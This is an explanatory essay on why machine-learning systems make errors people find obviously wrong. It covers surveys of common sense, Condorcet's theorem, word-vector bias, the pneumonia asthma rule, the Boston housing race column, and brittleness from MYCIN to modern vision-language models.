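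The press report also states that at least 75% of respondents rated about 44% of the statements as commonsensical, and that only 6.6% had everyone's agreement. The 75% may instead be a cutoff on the score, because Liu (2024) describes the paper's thresholds that way in *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of slides for a university reading group. Only about 23 people rated each statement, so "everyone" refers to a small group.

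Whiting and Watts then asked how many people share a whole set of beliefs. They looked for groups in which a fraction *p* of the people gave the same responses to a fraction *q* of the statements. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality a novel approach to thinking about common sense and measuring it* explains that people had to match in both their own opinions and their predictions about others to count as sharing a response. Nobody had rated all 4,407 statements, so Whiting and Watts trained a model on the 102,300 ratings they had and used it to predict how every person would answer every statement. They limited the search to 50 selected statements to keep it manageable. Liu reads from their graph that about 8% of people shared the same responses to a quarter of these statements, and almost nobody did so for half.

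Knowledge at Wharton quotes Whiting's conclusion that each person's idea of common sense "may be uniquely their own". This is true of whole collections of beliefs, but most people can still agree on each belief. If each person holds the majority view on any one statement with probability 0.8, independently of their views on the others, then about four people in five agree on each statement. But the chance that someone holds the majority view on all of twelve given statements is 0.8<sup>12</sup>, or about 7%, and for twenty-five it is 0.4%.

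For automated decisions, agreement on a single belief usually matters more than agreement on a whole set of beliefs. The uniform firm needs its customers to agree that nobody is ten feet tall, but they don't also need to agree about aphorisms. Whiting and Watts's result is a greater problem for anyone who wants to give a machine all of "human common sense", because hardly any two people would agree on everything that includes.

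### When agreement is evidence

Suppose that three people look at a camera's picture and each decides whether it shows a pedestrian. Each is right with probability 0.7, and their errors are independent, which means that one person's mistake makes another's no more or less likely. Their majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

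A majority can be right more often than any of its members, as the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. If every judge has the same probability above one half of being right, and the judges err independently, a larger group (of an odd size, to avoid ties) has a more accurate majority, and its accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows. If that probability is below one half, adding judges makes the majority less accurate.

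| Number of judges | Each right with probability 0.7, errors independent | Each right with probability 0.7, errors identical | Each right with probability 0.4, errors independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.700 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.700 | 0.317 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.700 | 0.247 |

Unanimity is stronger evidence than a bare majority. Three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time all agree in 37% of cases, and when they do, they are right 93% of the time (0.343 divided by 0.370). But if their errors are identical, they always agree and are still right only 70% of the time. Someone who doesn't know how the judges reached their answers cannot tell from their agreement whether their errors are independent or identical.

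Real groups usually fall between these extremes. If one picture in ten is so misleading that it fools everybody, no number of judges can push the majority's accuracy above 90%. Text from the internet has a worse version of this problem, because people copy from one another. If ten thousand websites copy a rumor from a single post, together they provide about as much evidence as one witness, but a program that counts sentences counts the rumor ten thousand times.

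People treat agreement as evidence. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* reports an experiment in which each participant saw 60 claims on an imitation social media site. The commenters on a claim either all agreed and cited different sources, all agreed and cited the same sources, or were split. Compared with a split, full agreement moved nearly all participants toward the claim, and the effect was stronger for claims that were more likely to have a true answer. That difference is sensible, because Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer.

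The theorem also explains why the largest group is not always the best one to ask. Most adults are much better than a coin toss at telling a person from a picture of a person, so a large crowd would judge Dong's portrait very reliably. On a question that only specialists understand, the crowd's accuracy may be near or below one half. Lewis's digest includes a study by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues of a multi-year forecasting competition in which small groups of elite forecasters beat larger crowds.

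### Shared prejudice and move 37

People can also agree on things that are unjust, and a program that learns from their writing can pick this up without anyone intending it. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) showed this using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program fits to a huge body of text so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The paper scored each word by its average similarity to a set of pleasant words, such as "love" and "peace", minus its average similarity to a set of unpleasant ones.

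Flowers scored as more pleasant than insects, and musical instruments as more pleasant than weapons, which most readers would accept as common sense. Names common among white Americans also scored as more pleasant than names common among black Americans on the same test. Male names were closer to words about careers, and female names to words about the family. These results matched biases that psychologists had already measured in people. The procedure was the same in every case, and nothing in the word counts distinguished the harmless preference for flowers from the prejudice about names.

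This is strong evidence against treating whatever text contains as consensus and encoding it, although word statistics don't measure opinions as directly as a survey does. A newspaper that reports on discrimination also puts certain names near unpleasant words, and most of its readers might reject the prejudice if asked. The 2017 word vectors are out of date, but developers still train language models on large collections of human writing.

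Some of the associations were accurate as descriptions. The closer an occupation's name was to female words, the larger the share of women who did that job in the United States. A company could use this to estimate how many nurses are women, but it would be unjust to use it to decide whether a man should get a nursing job, because who does a job now does not settle who ought to be hired. searchHub's complaint about the Boston housing data, which has a column on black residents, raises a similar question.

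Experts can share a mistake too. In March 2016, AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than players normally thought wise at that stage. One commentator said he had thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game and the match, and professionals came to admire the move.

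AlphaGo had a good measure of the consensus it departed from, because its designers had trained part of it on human games to predict what a person would play. It estimated the chance of a human choosing move 37 at about one in ten thousand. It played the move because its other calculations, which looked ahead and drew on games against itself, favored it. If the designers had forbidden any move that experts thought very unlikely, they would have ruled out move 37.

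But they would also have ruled out some bad moves. Lee won the fourth game after an unexpected move of his own, number 78. AlphaGo answered it with a mistake and, according to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, did not detect the mistake until around move 87. Several of its next moves looked terrible to the commentators, and this time they were right. In both games, the commentators' surprise was a sign that something unusual had happened, but they needed further analysis to tell whether it was brilliant or stupid.

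Another study in Lewis's digest, by Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot, found that the more novel an idea was, the more people disagreed about its value, and that people took this disagreement as a sign of risk. A system that follows consensus would therefore tend to reject good new ideas along with bad ones. How much this matters depends on what the system is for. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so AlphaGo could test unusual moves in millions of practice games without harming anyone. A bank cannot safely test unusual lending decisions on its customers at that scale.

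### Which consensus should a system follow?

One reply to these objections is to encode agreement only on plain facts, a limit Reid would have approved of. Whiting and Watts found the most agreement on such facts, and Condorcet's reasoning applies to them. This approach would cover both the jaywalking camera and the uniform firm's height estimates.

Plain facts are the safest things to encode, but a system limited to them would lack much of what people mean by judgment. The raters classed only 1,602 of the 4,407 statements as facts, and facts scored a modest 9.38 points higher on average. A bartender can't work out from facts alone whether a ban on ice in whisky should cover a whisky sour, nor can an official work out when to relax a rule. A system can also do something unjust with a fact that everyone accepts, as the example of the nurses shows.

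Another reply is to name the group whose agreement counts. Aristotle, whom Bauer quotes, recognized several possibilities when he spoke of opinions accepted "by everyone or by the majority or by the wise". Whiting and Watts asked raters whether "most other people" would agree, and let each rater decide who those people were. This made little difference for their purposes, since age, gender and political leaning hardly affected how well people scored, but all their raters lived in one country.

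A later, broader survey, the Global Study of Everyday Norms, asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate various behaviors were in particular situations, covering 150 combinations in all. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) uses these answers as its human standard and reports that, on average, 70% of the respondents in a society were students and the mean age was 28. Their answers on three broader values matched those from nationally representative surveys fairly well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.85. Even so, a developer who treated one country's figures as its consensus on table manners would be relying mostly on students' views.

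A country may also be too large a group. For *Common to Whom?* (2026), researchers asked five people in each of five regions of India 611 questions about everyday culture, and counted a region as agreeing on a question when at least four of the five gave equivalent answers. The regions agreed internally in 1,630 of 3,055 cases, only a little more than half. Five people are too few to represent a region, but the result doesn't support the idea of a single Indian common sense. Using smaller groups doesn't remove the problem. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticizes tests that treat the majority's answer as correct, and argues that broad demographic labels hide the differences within a group.

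People don't always think their group's norm should decide what to do. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), participants chose between following a cultural norm and a personal preference. Some cases produced a clear majority, but others split almost evenly. Participants were more inclined to follow the norm when the case was set in a culturally distant country, perhaps because they did not know when it was acceptable to break it. Asking outsiders may therefore make a community's rules look stricter than its own members find them.

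Developers should still name the group, so that customers know whose opinion the system is applying and people who were left out can complain. This works well for customs, such as whether a certain bar serves whisky with ice, but badly for justice, because a group can agree to treat outsiders unfairly. If all the landlords in a town refuse to rent to immigrants, labeling the refusal "the consensus of landlords" does not make it fair. The group must at least include the immigrants. Bauer mentions deliberative polls, in which a cross-section of the public studies and discusses a question before voting on it. These would probably give better answers than a quick survey, but they are slow and expensive, and a well-informed majority can still be unjust.

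For most automated decisions, the best of the replies is to treat a departure from consensus as a reason to check. *Regarding the use of common sense when evaluating research claims* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, takes this view of surprising scientific findings. Its author accepts that they may be true, but objects when researchers contradict common sense without discussing how much of our understanding would need revising. In the cases the post discusses, statistical errors and selective reporting explained the findings much more convincingly. By the same reasoning, an estimated height of 312 cm should stop an order until someone has checked the figure. It also follows that AlphaGo's designers could let move 37 stand, because the program had evidence for it beyond human habit.

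This approach can work even if consensus is sometimes wrong, as long as decisions that depart from it contain more errors than other decisions do. Somebody has to check those departures, using information that the consensus did not already supply. A reviewer who only asks what most people would say will reject every good decision that departs from consensus, such as AlphaGo's move 37.

A system that has learned a prejudice from people will usually make the same decisions they would, so nothing will prompt a check. If a bank's staff have always turned down applicants with certain names, and its model learns to do the same, the model's refusals will look normal to the staff. To find the fault, the bank would have to test decisions that surprise nobody, for example by submitting the same application under different names.

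## How does a model with good scores learn something everyone knows to be wrong?

Besides unnoticed shared prejudice, a model can contain a rule that any specialist would reject on sight. Developers may miss it because they often judge a model by its scores without looking at what it has learned. A well-known example comes from a 1990s American project on pneumonia.

### The asthma rule

The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and send the others home with antibiotics. Home treatment is cheaper and usually more comfortable. For low-risk patients it is also safer, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

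*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals. About 11% of them had died. The researchers fitted the models to 9,847 patients, chosen at random, and tested them on the other 4,352 (the held-out data). The methods included logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum of a patient's findings into a probability), a neural network, a program that learned if-then rules, and a method that looked up the most similar past patients.

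All eight models did well. When each selected the roughly 30% of patients it rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% of those selected died. For shares between 10% and 60%, the models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount that one of the rules the program learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. Physicians know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the treatment that kept them alive.

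Caruana and colleagues give no figures for this explanation, and they could not have got any from the records, because none of the 46 variables describes treatment. Admission decisions may also have contributed. The database covered only hospital patients, so if doctors admitted asthmatics with mild pneumonia but sent similar patients without asthma home, the asthmatics in the database would have been less ill on average. On either explanation, asthmatics did well because doctors already knew they were at risk.

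Physicians could spot the rule because the program printed its rules, although each of its models in the 1997 comparison contained between 90 and 427 of them. The neural network consisted of about 600 numerical weights that nobody could read as rules. Caruana and colleagues were certain that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too, but they report no test of this.

The researchers knew several ways to repair a network, such as retraining it without the asthma column, but they decided against using the networks on patients because they could not tell what other patterns needed repair. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers preferred logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowered risk, because they could see the weight on asthma and change it from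 negative to positive.

For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model, called a GA2M, to the same patients. If *p* is the probability of death, the model has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *f*<sub>46</sub>(*x*<sub>46</sub>) + ten terms for pairs of findings

Each *f* is a curve that shows how many points one finding adds to or subtracts from a patient's risk score. A score of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% chance of death. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that chance to 23% or more. A physician can check each curve and delete or redraw any that make no medical sense. Similarly, a monotonicity constraint applied during fitting would stop asthma from lowering a patient's predicted risk.

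Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing would score 0.5. Logistic regression scored 0.843, two methods that combine many decision trees scored 0.846 and 0.849, and the GA2M, which contained the asthma rule, scored highest, at 0.858. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted further investigation before changing the model.

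### How a correct fit gives a dangerous rule

This can happen even when the model is fitted correctly, as an example with invented numbers shows. The patients in each row are equally ill apart from their asthma.

| Patients | Care | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Intensive | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Asthma | Ordinary | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| **Asthma** | **All** | **1,000** | **65** | **6.5%** |
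| No asthma | Intensive | 900 | 36 | 4% |
| No asthma | Ordinary | 8,100 | 972 | 12% |
| **No asthma** | **All** | **9,000** | **1,008** | **11.2%** |

Under either kind of care, asthmatics die more often than other patients. In the totals they die less often, because 90% of them received intensive care, compared with 10% of the others. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It leads to harm as follows:

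1. The hospital's file has a column for asthma and a column for death, but none for care. The model can use only the totals.
2. Fitting finds the estimate with the smallest sum of squared errors for each group. For an estimate *p*, the asthmatics' sum is 65(1 − *p*)² + 935*p*², which is smallest at *p* = 0.065.
3. The model therefore gives asthmatics a risk of 6.5% and everyone else 11.2%. Both figures are correct for patients who receive the same care as before.
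4. The hospital decides to send home every patient with an estimated risk below 8%. All the asthmatics go home, and none of them gets intensive care.
5. If care at home is no better than ordinary hospital care, at least 200 of the next 1,000 asthmatics die, instead of 65.

The hospital needed to know the death rate of asthmatics at home, but the model predicted their death rate under the care that doctors used to give them. (Some people would call this a wrong objective rather than a lack of judgment.) Cooper and colleagues openly assumed that a patient with a very low chance of dying in the hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home, because their database contained nobody who had stayed at home. To check this properly, they would have had to send patients home at random, including some who were severely ill, and they rejected that as unethical.

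More records of the same kind would not help. The model's figure for asthmatics is a weighted average of two death rates:

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

With a sample of 1,000 asthmatics, the hospital could estimate this average only to between about 5% and 8%. With 100,000 asthmatics from the same hospitals, the range would shrink to between 6.3% and 6.7%, but this would be a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The pneumonia project had data on 9,847 patients, and Cooper and colleagues found that their neural network's error rate was unlikely to fall much further after about 3,000.

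The rule would look even more convincing if the doctors were more consistent. If they gave intensive care to 99% of asthmatics, the average would fall to about 5.2%. If they gave it to only half, the average would rise to 12.5%, above the rate for other patients, and the model would correctly rank asthma as a danger. When nearly every doctor acts on the same knowledge, the records contain few patients who show what happens without it, so a model trained on experts' records can fail to learn what the experts agree on.

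Adding a column for the type of care would solve the problem in the invented example, because the model could then compare asthmatics with other patients under ordinary care. In a real hospital, though, doctors tend to send the sickest patients to intensive care, so a model with the new column but no full measure of illness could wrongly learn that intensive care raises the risk of death. If doctors sent every asthmatic to intensive care, the data would include no asthmatics under ordinary care, and any estimate for them would be an extrapolation.

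A missing measurement in a medical record can reflect a doctor's decision. The company that compiled the pneumonia database entered a zero both when a measurement was normal and when nobody had taken it. The GA2M gave a lower risk to patients with a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a test related to kidney function. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors seldom ordered the test for patients who looked healthy, which would explain the lower risk. But if a patient had a zero because the hospital's laboratory was closed for the weekend, the model would lower that patient's estimated risk for no good reason.

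The database recorded heart rate as zero for 91% of patients and had no rates between 40 and 120 beats a minute, a range that includes practically every healthy adult. A nurse who entered a true reading of 80 would give the model a value absent from its training data. Caruana and colleagues discovered this only because they wondered why the model's heart rate curve had such an odd shape.

### A formula in the Boston housing data

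In the pneumonia records, the trouble came from what doctors had done and what nobody had written down. A dataset's makers can also build a doubtful assumption into a column. The Boston housing data, the leading example in searchHub's post, contain such a column, which is not the count of Black residents that the post describes. Fairlearn's *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset*, from a project that provides tools for finding unfairness in models, gives the formula:

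*B* = 1000(*Bk* − 0.63)²

Here *Bk* is the Black share of a town's population. *B* is 396.9 for a town with no Black residents, falls to 0 at a share of 63%, and rises to 136.9 for a town where everyone is Black. Shares of 0.53 and 0.73 both give 10, because 1000 × (−0.1)² = 1000 × 0.1² = 10. Every share above 26%, except 63%, has the same value as a second share, so nobody can recover those shares from the column alone.

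David Harrison and Daniel Rubinfeld compiled the data for a 1978 study that estimated how much households would pay for cleaner air. To isolate the effect of air pollution on house prices, they had to allow for other influences, and they thought race was one. They expected prices to fall as the Black share of the population rose from low to moderate levels, if white people regarded Black people as undesirable neighbors. At very high shares, they expected discrimination in the housing market to push prices up again.

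The formula turns this expectation into a parabola with its turning point at 63%. A linear model fitted to *B* can make the parabola steeper or flatter, or turn it upside down, but cannot move the turning point. A more flexible model still has to treat shares of 53% and 73% alike unless other columns help to tell them apart. Fairlearn objects that Harrison and Rubinfeld gave no basis for the 63% and no evidence that the relationship was a parabola. CMU Statistics' *Boston Housing and fairness assessment* reports another objection, that the parabola assumes an "ideal" proportion of Black residents. The word "ideal" is a slip, since Harrison and Rubinfeld expected prices to be lowest at the turning point.

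Thousands of programmers practised on these 506 rows of data because scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, included a copy. In *About the Boston housing prices dataset*, Grisel (2020) told the library's mailing list that scikit-learn's examples and tests no longer used the data, and asked what to do with the function that loaded it. The developers decided to remove the function from version 1.2. The warning in *sklearn.datasets.load_boston* gives their reasons: the column could not be converted back into the original shares, it was based on the assumption that racial self-segregation raised house prices, and the air-quality study had not adequately shown that this assumption was valid.

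In *Replacing the Boston Housing Prices dataset* (2017), an earlier discussion on the same list, one opponent of replacing the dataset argued that data about society reveal its inequalities, and that refusing to work with such data hides the problems without fixing them. This is a good reason to teach with the data, and Fairlearn keeps a copy for that purpose, with a warning. The argument is weaker for keeping a transformed column, because the column conceals the figures a student would need to study segregation.

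Deleting *B* is not enough either. ISLP's *Boston Data*, the documentation for a teaching package, describes a version of the dataset that omits *B* but keeps the "lower status" share of the population, which Harrison and Rubinfeld calculated from schooling and laboring jobs. Fairlearn warns that each column can serve as a proxy for the other, since discrimination affected people's access to schooling and jobs.

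The Boston data are a less clear case of artificial stupidity than the asthma rule. Any physician would reject the idea that asthma protects people from pneumonia, whereas buyers' prejudice may really have lowered some house prices in 1970, and a model that reflected this could predict those prices well. But most people would object to using the model to value homes today, which would carry the old prejudice into new prices. Both datasets were compiled for other purposes. The pneumonia database existed mainly to compare death rates between hospitals, and the Boston data to put a price on clean air.

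### Why held-out data fail to reveal the fault

Testing on held-out cases is good at catching a model that has only memorized its training data, because memorized answers don't help with new patients. The asthma rule passes because it also holds for new patients, as long as their doctors keep treating them as before. In the invented example, there would again be about 65 deaths among 1,000 held-out asthmatics from the same hospitals.

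Suppose a physician corrects the model by hand and gives asthmatics a risk of 20%, their death rate without intensive care. The correction could save lives, but it worsens the score, raising the sum of squared errors on those 1,000 held-out patients from 60.8 to 79.0. The uniform firm's programmer could choose the sensible height rule because both rules had equal scores, but a programmer who trusted the score here would undo the physician's correction.

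*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, 2005), a later study from the pneumonia project, stressed the importance of seeking the highest possible predictive performance. That is reasonable when better predictions lead to better decisions, but for patients with asthma, the model with the better score leads to the worse decision.

More elaborate testing of the same kind has the same weakness. Warmerdam showed this on the Boston data in *Accuracy as a Failure*. He tuned a model by cross-validation, splitting the data into five parts and using each in turn as the test set. The computer tried many settings and ranked them by their average squared error. His plot of predicted against actual prices was reasonably straight, although the model gave one house a negative price. Only then did he look at the column names and point out the formula that included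 the racial share. All five parts contained that column, so no way of dividing the data could have revealed the problem.

Testers could try the model on patients from other hospitals. Cooper and colleagues divided their patients at random, so the same hospitals supplied the training and test cases. Testing the model at a hospital that gave asthmatics only ordinary care would have shown that the rule was wrong, because asthmatics there would have died far more often than the model predicted. But such a hospital would be hard to find if physicians everywhere know that asthma is dangerous.

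Caruana (2017) asked an audience to imagine a model fitted to a million patients, with thousands of excellent clinical variables and an AUC of 0.95 on the test set. He said emphatically that it would not be safe to use unless a human expert could understand and edit it first. His results suggest that reading a model is not always enough. Physicians immediately recognized the asthma rule as false, but the curves for chest pain and chronic lung disease gave him only a suspicion, which the records could not confirm.

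A trial of the decisions would provide better evidence. Cooper and colleagues proposed giving a model to some randomly chosen clinicians and comparing their patients' health with that of other clinicians' patients. This would measure what happens after doctors act on the model's predictions, which old records cannot show. But a trial also puts patients at risk from any dangerous rule the researchers have not yet found, so the project would not test its neural networks this way.

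## How does it differ from brittleness?

The asthma rule escaped notice because it kept working for new patients from the same hospitals. Many models have the opposite problem, which engineers call brittleness. They do well on cases like those in their training data and badly once conditions change. Testers can measure brittleness as the drop in a system's accuracy between its training conditions and new ones.

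In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) report how two image-recognition networks, ResNet-50 and BiT, performed on ordinary pictures from ImageNet, altered copies of those pictures, and ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Pictures | ResNet-50 correct | Drop (points) | BiT correct | Drop (points) |
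|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | – | 86.2% | – |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 15.2 | 72.3% | 13.9 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 56.2 | 55.5% | 30.7 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 50.0 | 52.0% | 34.2 |

BiT, the larger network, was first trained on a much bigger collection and is less brittle in every row. The ObjectNet drops are approximate because ObjectNet covers just 113 of ImageNet's thousand categories. A drop counts against a system only if the picture still contains enough information to identify the object. Some photographs are too blurred for anyone to name the object, so a fair test also gives people the same pictures.

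This definition of brittleness does not involve common sense. Researchers linked the two in the 1980s, while trying to explain why expert systems failed.

### MYCIN and Cyc

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called expert systems "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned and usually did not recognize their own limitations. He blamed this brittleness on their lack of common sense.

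McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It applied if-then rules to the patient's symptoms and laboratory results to recommend antibiotics. Used as intended, it scored better than practicing physicians and about as well as experts in bacterial diseases. But if a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy expected the drug to kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before the two weeks were up.

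MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms and drugs, but not illness or death, so it could not compare the length of a treatment with the time the patient had left. A physician makes that comparison without noticing, knowing from medicine that cholera can kill within days and knowing, as every adult does, that drugs cannot help a patient who has died.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, agreed with McCarthy about the cause of brittleness and proposed a remedy. They thought that people cope with surprises by falling back on increasingly general knowledge when their specialized knowledge runs out. Cyc was meant to give programs that general knowledge. Its staff encoded what articles in a one-volume encyclopedia stated, and then what the writers had assumed readers already knew. From the sentences "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened," they extracted the unstated facts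 that Wellington outlived Napoleon and had heard the news. They then had to explain why he would have heard it, which led them to rivalry, gossip and newspapers.

In 1985, an average article still needed dozens of new common-sense entries. Lenat and his co-authors guessed that this would fall to about one entry for every ten articles once they had covered the first few thousand. They estimated that entering all 30,000 articles would take roughly 150 person-years, and they planned to finish in about a decade.

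The Cyc project went on for four decades. It produced about 30 million assertions and took 2,000 person-years and $200 million, according to an essay by Yuxi Liu quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). (Denning's publisher counts 25 million entries.) Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough, and Liu concludes that it never came. The 1985 plan included connecting Cyc to existing expert systems and measuring whether they improved, which was a good test of McCarthy's diagnosis that programs are brittle because they lack common sense. A clear success would have been strong evidence for the diagnosis. The failure is harder to interpret, because the diagnosis may have been right and the mistake may have been trying to write common sense down by hand.

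### Shortcuts

A learned system derives its rules from training data instead of having people write them, so its brittleness needs a different explanation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) attributes much of it to shortcuts, which are rules that work on test cases resembling the training data but fail on others.

Their simplest example is a network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures perfectly. The network could go by shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. It learned to go by position. When the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing.

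Nothing in the training pictures makes shape the correct rule. Geirhos and his co-authors admit that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people usually have clear expectations and, in this case, go by shape. A shortcut is therefore a case of missing consensus that stays hidden until the conditions change.

Real networks have done the same with cows, which they recognized on grass but not on a beach. Another network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals. It had learned to tell the hospitals apart, for example by a metal token on one hospital's scans, and this helped because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

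### Equal scores, different behavior

The rule a network learns can depend on chance. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models with about the same score on held-out data. The uniform firm's two height rules were a small example. In a larger one, the researchers trained ResNet-50 fifty times and changed only the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary pictures and of 2.4 points on pixelated ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary pictures was little help in predicting its accuracy on pixelated ones.

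The mathematics is easiest to follow in another of their examples, a forecast of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of

*β* − 1/*D*

where *β* is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and *D* is the number of days that person stays infectious. The first weeks of data reveal only this difference. Suppose it is 0.2 per day. Then *β* = 0.4 with *D* = 5 fits, because 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and so does *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10, because 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

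The two forecasts diverge later. In this kind of model, if almost everyone can catch the disease at the start, the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln *R*)/*R*, where *R* = *β* × *D*. The first pair of values gives *R* = 2 and a peak of 15%, and the second gives *R* = 3 and a peak of 30%. If the second forecast is correct, a health service that happened to receive the first might prepare only half the beds it needs. Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious.

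### Familiar objects in strange poses

People hardly need training to recognize a bus lying on its side. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested whether image classifiers could recognize objects in unusual poses. They showed Inception-v3, a Google network, pictures made from detailed computer models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck. The network named 83% correctly in the usual views. When the researchers placed and turned each object at random, the network was right in only 3.09% of poses for the median object. Turning an object by as little as eight degrees could change a right answer into a wrong one.

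The 97% is not an estimate of how often such a network would fail on a road, because the random positions included distant ones, where the objects looked small, and angles drivers rarely see, such as a fire truck from underneath. But people could easily recognize many of the misclassified pictures.

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people and neural networks on 51 kinds of object, upright and rotated. Each question offered two names, so guessing would score 50%. With unlimited time, people named 98.9% of the rotated objects correctly, while the best of five networks built only for vision scored 70.1%. This comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers chose almost half of the rotated poses because another network had got them wrong. On the remaining poses, the best network scored 82% and people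 were still nearly perfect.

Vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, had mixed results. Versions of GPT-4 and Claude did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, so at least one general-purpose model had come close to the human figure by 2024. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), a thesis that tested this remedy only on the smaller model Gemma-3, reports that extra training on rotated pictures fully corrected its errors with them. A similar remedy was less effective in 2018, when Alcorn and his co-authors found that training on strange poses of their 30 objects did not help much with other objects of the same kinds.

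Shortcuts have lasted longer. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) checks for them by asking the questions again without the pictures. The accuracy of three open models fell by up to 60 points on some tasks, as it should, but barely changed on three others. Gemma4-31B, one of the three models, answered every question correctly without the pictures on a multiple-choice test with a fixed layout. *PragMatch* (2026) tests whether models can tell a deliberate clash between text and picture from a plain mismatch. In a similar check, all but one of the open models included did better without the picture.

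A larger model size may help. *Chimera* (2025) compared 15 models on real and blank pictures and found that the larger ones relied somewhat less on the wording of the question. Most of the models in these checks are fairly small, so the results may not carry over to the strongest systems.

### Returning to the training conditions

A simple test distinguishes brittleness from artificial stupidity. After an error, the tester returns the system to its training conditions, changes as little else as possible, and checks whether the error disappears.

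If a classifier mislabels an overturned bus, a tester can show it the same bus upright and from the front. If it now labels the bus correctly, the unusual angle caused the error, and the classifier is brittle. MYCIN was also brittle. Its advice on blood infections, the kind of case it was built for, was as good as an expert's. The asthma rule's error is not brittleness, because the model will still rate asthmatics as safer to send home if a tester goes back to the same hospitals and the same kind of patients.

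The test requires some knowledge of the training conditions. The camera system that reported Dong Mingzhu may have been trained on pictures containing only real pedestrians. If so, her portrait on the bus was a new condition and the system was brittle. Or the training pictures may have been full of unlabeled advertisements, and the error would persist under the training conditions. An outsider cannot tell which is true without the training pictures.

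An error can also show both brittleness and artificial stupidity. The uniform firm's line is accurate for children aged 4 to 10, so its estimate of 312.4 cm for a 40-year-old customer is a textbook case of brittleness. It is also a clear case of artificial stupidity, since anyone would reject the figure. The test does not show whether people would have known better, so testers have to ask people separately.

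A brittle model can fail where a person would not have known better. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predicted the pressure inside people's eyes partly from their genes. All did about equally well on British people, but their accuracy varied far more on people of other backgrounds. The models were brittle, but common sense would not have helped, because nobody has an intuition about which genetic variants affect the eye.

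The overlap with brittleness is large because common sense is much of what people use when conditions change. The experiment with rotated objects gives this some support. When people saw a picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy on rotated objects fell toward that of the networks. Ollikka and colleagues infer that people need additional mental processes, which take time, to recognize the objects. They do not know what these processes are, and rotating an object in the mind may have little to do with common sense.

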